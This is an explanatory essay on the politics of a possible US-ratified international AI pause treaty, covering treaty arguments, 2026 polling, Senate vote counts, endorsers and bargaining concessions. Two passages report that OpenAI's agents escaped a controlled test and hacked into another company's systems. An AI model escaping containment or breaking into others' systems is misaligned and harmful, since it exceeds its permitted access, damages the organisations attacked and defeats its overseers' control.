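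They think no company or country can fix this by stopping alone. They estimate that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that if the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. This is the main argument for an international agreement over a domestic law.

Scher and colleagues give two reasons not to wait until the danger is clearer. First, nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce a dangerous system. Second, once one exists, governments have to control everyone who uses it as well as everyone who might train another. Other people hope that AI itself can soon do the alignment research, which would allow a shorter pause. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may not be capable enough for the work, and more capable ones may not be trustworthy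 enough.

The draft's supporters also admit that governments could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence.

### The case against

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025), published by Lawfare, a site on national security law, is the fullest reply from the other side. Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and Keegan McBride is affiliated with the Foundation for American Innovation. They think the United States gains in military strength, medicine and economic growth by leading in AI, and that the countries asking for treaties mostly want to reduce that lead. They argue that if Washington bound itself, China would use the time to catch up or pull ahead. They expect illiberal governments to cheat when their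 security is at stake, and point out that China refused to sign even a nonbinding statement on military AI.

They also doubt that inspection could work. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large equipment, so inspectors know what to look for. Checking AI systems would take deep access to models, data and code, which governments and companies would be unlikely to give. Training is expensive now, but as its cost falls, inspectors would have more places to check.

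McBride and Thierer question how countries would ever agree on what a "safe" or "aligned" model is. Under MIRI's draft, that question can wait until the time comes to lift the limits, because inspectors don't need an answer to count chips. Their point about falling costs is harder to answer. Scher and colleagues accept it and give it as their reason for restricting research, whereas McBride and Thierer take it as a reason not to try. The remaining dispute is whether governments can stop research they can't see, and experience with nuclear inspection provides little evidence on that.

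The two sides also start from different estimates of the danger. In January 2025, McBride and Thierer described extinction as a hypothesized scenario and cited research that plays down the threat of AI-made weapons. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems. That September, Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 percent. The escape makes loss of control harder to dismiss as hypothetical, though neither it nor Hubinger's estimate proves that extinction is likely.

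Conservative senators would have other objections. Those who oppose treaties on sovereignty grounds, such as Steven Groves of the Heritage Foundation, would object that the draft gives China a seat on a council and puts foreign inspectors inside American companies. Conservatives are divided on AI, though. Steve Bannon, a close ally of Trump, has called for federal action, as has Bernie Sanders, the progressive senator from Vermont.

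### What each party's voters think

Polls in the fall of 2026 found a good deal of worry about AI in both parties. In an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults in late September, 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly, including a majority of Republicans (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to treat keeping AI under human control as a high priority, with little difference between the parties, according to the Associated Press's story on the poll (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

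A Reuters/Ipsos poll of registered voters that ended in early October found majorities of both parties in favor of stricter AI regulation, according to International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026). *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, gives the poll's results on data centers by party.

| Statement | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
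| AI is developing too quickly (Labow) | 76% | 54% | 22 points |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly (International Business Times) | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| The government should limit data center construction (商傳媒) | 69% | 43% | 26 points |

These gaps are smaller than the roughly 35-point gap Gallup found on climate in 2008, though the comparison is rough because the questions differ. But Gallup found no such gap on climate in 1998, while opinion on AI is already somewhat divided before any president has proposed a treaty.

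A third of Republicans in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. That is a large minority to criticize their own party's president, and it suggests that many Republicans had not yet taken their view of AI from him.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 percent trusted the Democrats to handle AI better, 21 percent trusted the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither. Only about half of each party's supporters preferred their own side. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a mid-September New York Times/Siena poll in which Republicans led by 42 to 40. Both margins are too small to mean much. Far more respondents picked a party in the Times/Siena poll (82 percent) than in the AP-NORC poll (44 percent), which let people answer that they trusted neither or both. Voters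 seem to lean toward a party when pressed, but without much conviction.

AI was still the only issue in the Times/Siena poll on which Republicans led. That could make Republican candidates less willing to give up the issue, or less worried about defending a slowdown.

### Worry and the lead over China

Republicans and Democrats both worry about AI, but they differ more over what to give up for safety. In the AP-NORC poll, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to call economic growth and competing with other countries such as China highly important. In a Politico poll in September, 63 percent of respondents said there was a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and possibly fall behind. According to Goddard's summary of the results in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (2026), Trump's voters in particular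 wanted to keep the lead over other countries.

Other polls found much more support for caution. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange reports, 55 percent called slowing AI development a good thing and 13 percent called it a bad thing. In the same poll, 73 percent thought developing AI safely and responsibly was more important than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 percent thought the opposite. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival and 86 percent favored independent safety standards for AI companies.

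The wording probably explains most of the difference. Hardly anyone is against safety, and a person can choose "safely and responsibly" while assuming that the country will stay ahead anyway. Politico's question stated the tradeoff and is closer to what a senator's opponent would ask in a campaign, so it is a better guide to how voters might react to a pause once politicians were fighting over it.

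Even that question is about slowing down and perhaps falling behind, not about an agreement with China. Under MIRI's draft, China would stop too. Some voters who refuse to fall behind might accept a mutual limit, as most Republican senators accepted mutual limits on missiles under Reagan. Others would expect China to cheat, and so would see a mutual pause as falling behind. How far Republican voters' worry turns into support for a treaty may therefore depend on the argument over inspection.

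Trump opposes slowing AI down because he thinks China would gain, and he has attacked people who warn of disaster. In the fall of 2026 he announced that several leading developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent audits, but the agreements set no penalty for breaking them. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent of adults disapproved of his handling of AI. Other Republicans have been less categorical, and Rothschild describes Democrats as "all over the map".

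### Bills in Congress

Congress had not passed a law regulating AI by the midterm elections in November 2026, and the proposed bills have little bipartisan support. In September, Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. A domestic ban shares the central goal of MIRI's draft, but unless other countries adopted one too, it would be open to McBride and Thierer's charge that the United States was restricting only itself.

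The SAFE AI Act is less sweeping and has one Republican backer. It is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors are circulating for comment. The publication Transformer reported in December that the bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. This would give a president some of the domestic authority that a pause would need and that existing law doesn't clearly provide, but it would not limit what China does.

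A single Republican backer is weak evidence of how the party would vote, but it does show that a Republican can support limits on the pace of AI without the political cover of a treaty that binds China. Activists may also matter more than polls, as they probably did with the disability convention. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who warns about AI's risks, said that fall that AI was not the issue most Americans cared about most.

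### Agreements that have not gone to the Senate

Trump's government reached understandings with China on AI in September and November 2026 without submitting either one to the Senate, so no senator has had to vote on a promise to China about AI.

The United States has also signed one AI treaty. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, drew up the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, and the Biden administration signed it in 2024. The Senate has not voted on it. Members promise to "adopt or maintain" measures that put its principles into effect, though McBride and Thierer complain that it gives little idea of how. The convention has no cap on training like the one MIRI proposes. Since a country can comply partly by keeping laws it already has, a later president might try to join the convention without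 asking the Senate, as Obama did with the Paris Agreement.

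## How an AI pause treaty could reach 67 votes, or fail to

No president has proposed a treaty to pause AI, so nobody can say how senators would vote on one. In the Senate that meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold 56 seats, counting the independents who sit with them, and Republicans will hold 44. If all 56 Democrats voted for a pause treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans, a quarter of the party's senators, to reach 67.

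### The new Senate

Before the midterms, Republicans held 53 Senate seats and Democrats 47 (Stanton and Bickerton, *Midterms map shows Senate before and after*, 2026). Democrats then took nine Republican seats, the party's biggest gain in almost 70 years (Associated Press, *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*, 2026). Alaska, the last race called, settled the majority at 56 to 44 (The National, *Mary Peltola wins Alaska to secure 56-44 Senate majority for Democrats*, 2026). Even a second gain of nine seats would leave Democrats two short of 67.

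The table below shows how many votes a treaty would get in the new Senate and the outgoing one if it won the same share of Republicans as each of five earlier treaties. All five came to a vote under Democratic presidents. The totals assume that all 100 senators vote and are rounded down to whole senators. They are illustrations, not forecasts, because an AI pause differs from every treaty in the table.

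| Republicans vote as they did on | Share in favor | 2027 Senate, all Democrats in favor | 2027 Senate, five Democrats against | 2025–2026 Senate, all Democrats in favor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test Ban Treaty, 1999 | 7% | 59 | 54 | 50 |
| Disability convention, 2012 | 17% | 63 | 58 | 56 |
| New START, 2010 | 33% | 70 | 65 | 64 |
| Kigali Amendment, 2022 | 44% | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1997 | 53% | 79 | 74 | 74 |
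| Republicans needed for 67 | | 11 of 44 | 16 of 44 | 20 of 53 |

If Republicans supported a pause treaty at the rate they supported New START, it would pass in the new Senate with three votes to spare, but would have fallen three votes short in the old one. The new Senate is about as favorable as the one that approved New START, when Obama needed votes from nine of the 42 Republicans. If three Republicans missed the vote, as in 2010, a pause treaty would need only 65 votes, nine of them from Republicans.

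The assumption that every Democrat votes yes may not hold. Kondik (2026), in *The New Shape of the Senate*, counts 18 Democratic seats in states that Trump won in 2024, seven of them in states he won by ten points or more. If five of those 18 senators voted no, the treaty would need 16 Republicans, or 36 percent of them. If Republicans supported it at the same rate as New START, only 14 would vote yes. With those 14 votes, the treaty would pass with exactly 67 if three Democrats voted no, and fail if four did.

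Democrats from these states won't necessarily oppose a pause. Elissa Slotkin of Michigan, which Trump won, called in December for an immediate pause on developing the most advanced AI models and on building data centers (Popli, 2026, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*). But a senator from Mississippi or Kansas would face different voters.

Past rates of Republican support may overstate how many Republicans would vote for a treaty in this Senate. No Republican will represent a state that Kamala Harris carried, and only three will represent states that Trump won by less than ten points. So at least eight of the 11 Republicans needed would have to come from states he won by ten or more. After the 2012 election, nine Republican senators represented states that Obama carried. Susan Collins of Maine, who voted for New START, was the last Republican from a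 Harris state, and she lost in November. Senators from safer states usually have more to fear from a primary than from a Democrat, although the Democratic wins in Kansas and Mississippi may have made some of them feel less safe.

### If a Republican president signs

Trump's term runs until January 2029, so any pause treaty sent to the Senate elected in 2026 would have to come from him. The voting record suggests that his signature would make 67 votes much easier to reach. Since 1972, at least 88 percent of voting Republicans have supported each major arms treaty with Moscow that a Republican president signed. Only 53 percent supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, which a Republican president also signed, but the Senate voted on it under Clinton. If 88 percent of the 44 Republicans voted yes, the treaty would have 38 votes and need only 29 of the 56 Democrats.

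One reason is that conservatives who distrust a treaty have few ways to punish a president of their own party. Kreps and colleagues recount that during the 1972 SALT I summit, Nixon's aide Alexander Haig warned Henry Kissinger that the Republican right would cause trouble, but added that "they have nowhere else to go".

Democrats would also find such a treaty hard to reject. In September 2026, 17 Democratic senators wrote to Trump before his meeting with Xi Jinping, according to IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026). They asked for a formal agreement on how both countries develop, test and use advanced AI, with technical ways to check compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause, and cited Soviet-American arms control as proof that rivals can verify a deal.

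The letter is evidence for 17 votes, not 56. The five signers IANS names all represent states Harris won. Democrats would also control the Senate floor, and some would not want to give Trump a diplomatic success. Democrats' near-unanimous support for Republican presidents' arms treaties is strong evidence against this concern, but the latest of those votes was in 2003.

A Republican president's support is not always enough. George W. Bush backed the Law of the Sea Convention, but the full Senate never voted on it. A pause would also burden American business far more than past arms treaties did.

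Getting the treaty signed is the bigger difficulty. In a September post, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and wrote that AI would not be stopped during his term (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). He also said in the post that Xi had announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way. Later that month the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). In November Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither agreement limits model training.

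### If a Democratic president signs and the parties split

A Democratic president could send the Senate a treaty no earlier than January 2029, after voters have filled another third of its seats. Kondik thinks Republicans may need more than one election to win back the majority, so 56 Democrats is a reasonable starting point, though perhaps a high one.

Under Democratic presidents, Republican support in the table ranges from 7 to 53 percent, a range that includes both clear defeat and easy approval. The treaties with the highest Republican support had advantages that a pause would lack. A Republican president had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Kigali Amendment had industry support and a domestic law already in place. New START is a closer match, because it put equal limits on a rival and included inspections. Like the Test Ban Treaty, a pause would also be weakened by doubts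 about detecting cheating and by the lack of an obvious end date.

Congress could make a pause treaty more like Kigali by first limiting AI training in the United States. The treaty would then require nothing new of American companies while binding their Chinese competitors. But that law would be hard to pass, and Republicans could object that, until the treaty took effect, the law would hold back only American companies.

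In the fall of 2026, Republicans differed widely among themselves on AI, as did Democrats, though Democrats generally favored stricter rules, according to Touchberry's *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (2026). Republican Josh Hawley of Missouri and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill for a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems. Republican John Kennedy of Louisiana wanted developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models. He tried to advance his bill by unanimous consent, but Republican Rand Paul blocked it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

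Neither bill would pause AI development, and two senators are far short of 11. Hawley's position put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He is also unlikely to vote for any treaty. He cast the only vote against admitting Finland and Sweden to NATO in 2022, and one of the two votes against the Chile tax treaty in 2023.

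Republican leaders already had an argument against a pause. Mike Johnson, then speaker of the House, rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", as quoted in *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). A treaty that bound China would answer this objection in principle, but in practice the debate would shift to whether China would comply. On that question, a Democratic president would have the same credibility problem as the dove in Kreps and colleagues' model.

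That problem could be severe for a president who had campaigned for a domestic pause regardless of what China did. A president known to oppose a one-sided pause would be more convincing.

### If a disaster changes minds

Supporters of a pause sometimes expect a serious AI accident to win over the senators they still need for 67 votes. Solender notes that the parties in Congress now cooperate most often in response to crises, and cites three laws passed in 2021 and 2022, after the Capitol attack and the COVID pandemic. The infrastructure law passed the Senate by 69 to 30, the semiconductor and research law by 64 to 33, and the gun safety law by 65 to 33. Between 15 and 19 Republicans voted for each.

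Under the two-thirds rule, the infrastructure law would have passed and the other two would each have failed by one vote. Still, the same shares of Republican support would be enough in the 2027 Senate if every Democrat voted yes.

These laws are weak evidence that a pause treaty could pass. Two of them mostly spent money, which is easier to agree on than giving up a product. The gun law is a closer comparison, because it tightened rules a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. But it was modest, and Congress had done little after many earlier shootings. The pandemic became a partisan issue within months.

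The history of arms control is mixed on whether alarming events help a treaty pass. The Senate approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, with 76 percent of voting Republicans in favor, but the parties were much closer then and Henry Jackson, a hawk, endorsed the treaty. Events in 1979 made SALT II harder to pass. Even before the invasion of Afghanistan, reports in August of a Soviet brigade in Cuba had delayed the hearings and raised doubts about whether American intelligence could catch cheating, as Kreps and colleagues describe.

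The effect of an AI disaster would probably depend on whom senators blamed. If an American company lost control of its own model, limiting training would seem like the obvious response. If the system was Chinese, many senators would see reasons to develop AI faster and to doubt that China would keep to a treaty.

In the fall of 2026, after the hack by OpenAI's agents, current and former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic warned publicly about the dangers of the companies' products. Several bipartisan proposals followed within a week, but Congress left for its election recess without passing any. A far worse event could have a much larger effect, but nothing in the record shows how large.

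### Who could vouch for the treaty

Senators worried about China cheating would need to hear from someone they trust on China. In the model, an endorser must be someone who would reject the treaty if the rival were going to cheat. That rules out anyone who wants AI slowed whether or not China complies, and points to China hawks on the Armed Services, Intelligence or Foreign Relations committees, who see classified reports. Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who organized the 2015 letter to Iran's leaders, would be about as convincing an endorser as possible, but he would also be among the hardest to win over, and perhaps no concession would be enough.

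Defense and intelligence officials could say whether the United States would detect a secret training run. Kreps and colleagues consider the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff necessary but not always sufficient for an arms treaty, partly because presidents can appoint officials who agree with them. Retired officials from Republican administrations would probably carry more weight, as they did for New START. The views of those who had opposed earlier agreements with China would matter most.

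*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development on one Saturday in September 2026. Later that month, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for global cooperation at the United Nations, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (ABC News, 2026). A company's warning is more believable when it asks for limits on its own product, because that goes against its immediate interest.

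Skeptics can answer that industry leaders may want rules that keep smaller rivals out. DuPont stood to gain from limits on CFCs, and the Senate still approved the Montreal Protocol. But DuPont had substitutes to sell, while Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, although OpenAI had postponed its plans (Huamani and Chan, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (ABC News, 2026) reports that other technology companies disagreed with a coordinated slowdown. The companies know how dangerous their models are, but they have no special knowledge of whether China would keep its word, which is the main doubt about a treaty.

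A Republican senator would also want activists' backing. Amy Kremer, a member of the Republican National Committee who chairs a group called Humans First, has called for guardrails on AI that don't let China win the race. Support from someone like her could make a yes vote safer in a primary, though she could not tell senators whether inspections work.

### What a president could offer

Extra weapons spending, the usual side payment in arms control, partly offsets a treaty's cuts. Kreps and colleagues point out that the country's total military effort then falls by less than the treaty's cuts alone would imply. But the treaty still limits the weapons it names. Obama's modernization money, for example, made American warheads more reliable without raising the number allowed.

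Keeping a concession separate from the treaty is harder with AI, because the same chips can train commercial and military models.

| Concession | Who might want it | How it could fit with a pause | How it could defeat a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for military AI | Defense hawks | Pays for drones, cyber defense and other specialized systems | Pays for training above the cap, or for forbidden research |
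| Tighter chip controls on China | China hawks in both parties | Stay in force until inspectors have found China's existing chips | Lead China to refuse the treaty, or to make more chips in secret |
| Faster permits for data centers | States and companies that want the investment | New sites run existing models under inspection | Extra chips let a country resume large training runs within days |

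Money for military AI is the closest parallel to New START. A president could offer a lot of it, since drones and specialized systems don't need the largest models. Hawks would probably ask for more, starting with an exemption for the Department of War. That exemption would defeat the pause, because China would demand the same one and both governments would keep racing in their defense laboratories.

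China could also object to smaller payments, though Moscow apparently did not. Kreps and colleagues concede that side payments might not work in some cases if a rival could insist on a ceiling for activities outside the treaty. China would have good reason to insist on one, because it would find it hard to tell permitted military AI from forbidden military AI.

A Democratic president would face little domestic opposition to chip controls. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, has pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and Slotkin wants to pause sales of powerful chips to China. But the treaty needs China's signature, and China may expect easier access to chips in return for accepting limits on their use. If the president promised hawks that the controls would be permanent, China could have little reason to sign.

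There is more room to bargain over data centers. Slotkin would stop new construction, but a treaty that let companies keep running their existing models could allow it. The risk is the number of chips the country could have. At half speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100s could do the computing behind DeepSeek-R1 in about a day. If the country had millions of such chips and later left the treaty, other members would have little time to respond. Any treaty that allowed new data centers would depend heavily on inspectors and devices that limit what the chips can do.

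Some concessions would help the pause. Hawley's evaluation program and Kennedy's kill switch would give the government or companies more control over existing systems. A president could back these bills without weakening the treaty, but the bills would appeal mainly to Republicans who already worry about AI.

### The 60 votes for a joint resolution

If a president submitted the agreement to both houses as a joint resolution, supporters would need 60 senators to end debate. With 56 Democrats in favor, they would need four Republicans, or 9 percent of that party's senators. If Republicans backed the resolution at the rate they backed the Test Ban Treaty, it would have 59 votes. At every other rate in the table, it would have at least 60. If five Democrats voted no, supporters would need nine Republicans, which they would get at New START's rate but not at the disability convention's.

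Democrats will also control the House from January 2027, so a joint resolution would not have to get past a hostile speaker, as it would have in 2012. But Congress cannot make an agreement with China by itself, and if it passed a pause for American companies, Trump could veto it. Overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both houses, so the Senate would again need 67 votes. The lower threshold is therefore most useful to a president who wants the agreement and has a friendly House and a few willing senators from the other party.

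### One party as the pause's home

Several of the most prominent calls to stop or pause AI in the fall of 2026 came from the left. Bernie Sanders's bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet department for AI (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Every senator who signed the September letter to Trump was a Democrat. In the interview where she called for a pause, Slotkin also said that "Republicans had their shot and they did absolutely nothing."

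If the Democrats adopted the pause as their cause, Democratic votes for the treaty would be more reliable. Supporters would also have a majority leader willing to schedule it, which matters because treaties often fail without ever getting a vote. And they would have enough votes to defeat hostile conditions, which need only a simple majority to pass.

Appealing to party loyalty could lose the treaty more votes than it gains. It could win back five wavering Democrats, but the treaty would lose seven votes if Republican support fell from New START's rate to the disability convention's, and 11 if it fell to the Test Ban Treaty's. Party loyalty can bring Democratic support to at most 56 votes, and the other 11 must come from Republicans, whom the campaign would be running against.

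A pause treaty would reach 67 votes more easily as a Republican cause. If all 44 Republicans voted yes, it would need 23 of the 56 Democrats, and Democrats have rarely refused a Republican president's arms treaty. But Republican leaders oppose a pause. If a Democratic president sought a joint resolution instead, it would matter less that the pause was a Democratic cause, since the resolution would need only four Republican votes if all the Democrats supported it.

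Senators from both parties have already proposed bipartisan committees on AI. Slotkin wants a House-Senate committee on AI safety, modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Congress set up in 1946. Paul, while blocking Kennedy's bill, proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy objected that another study would delay action. But a standing committee with access to classified information could give a few Republican senators the recognized expertise they would need to endorse a treaty credibly, years before a president signed one.
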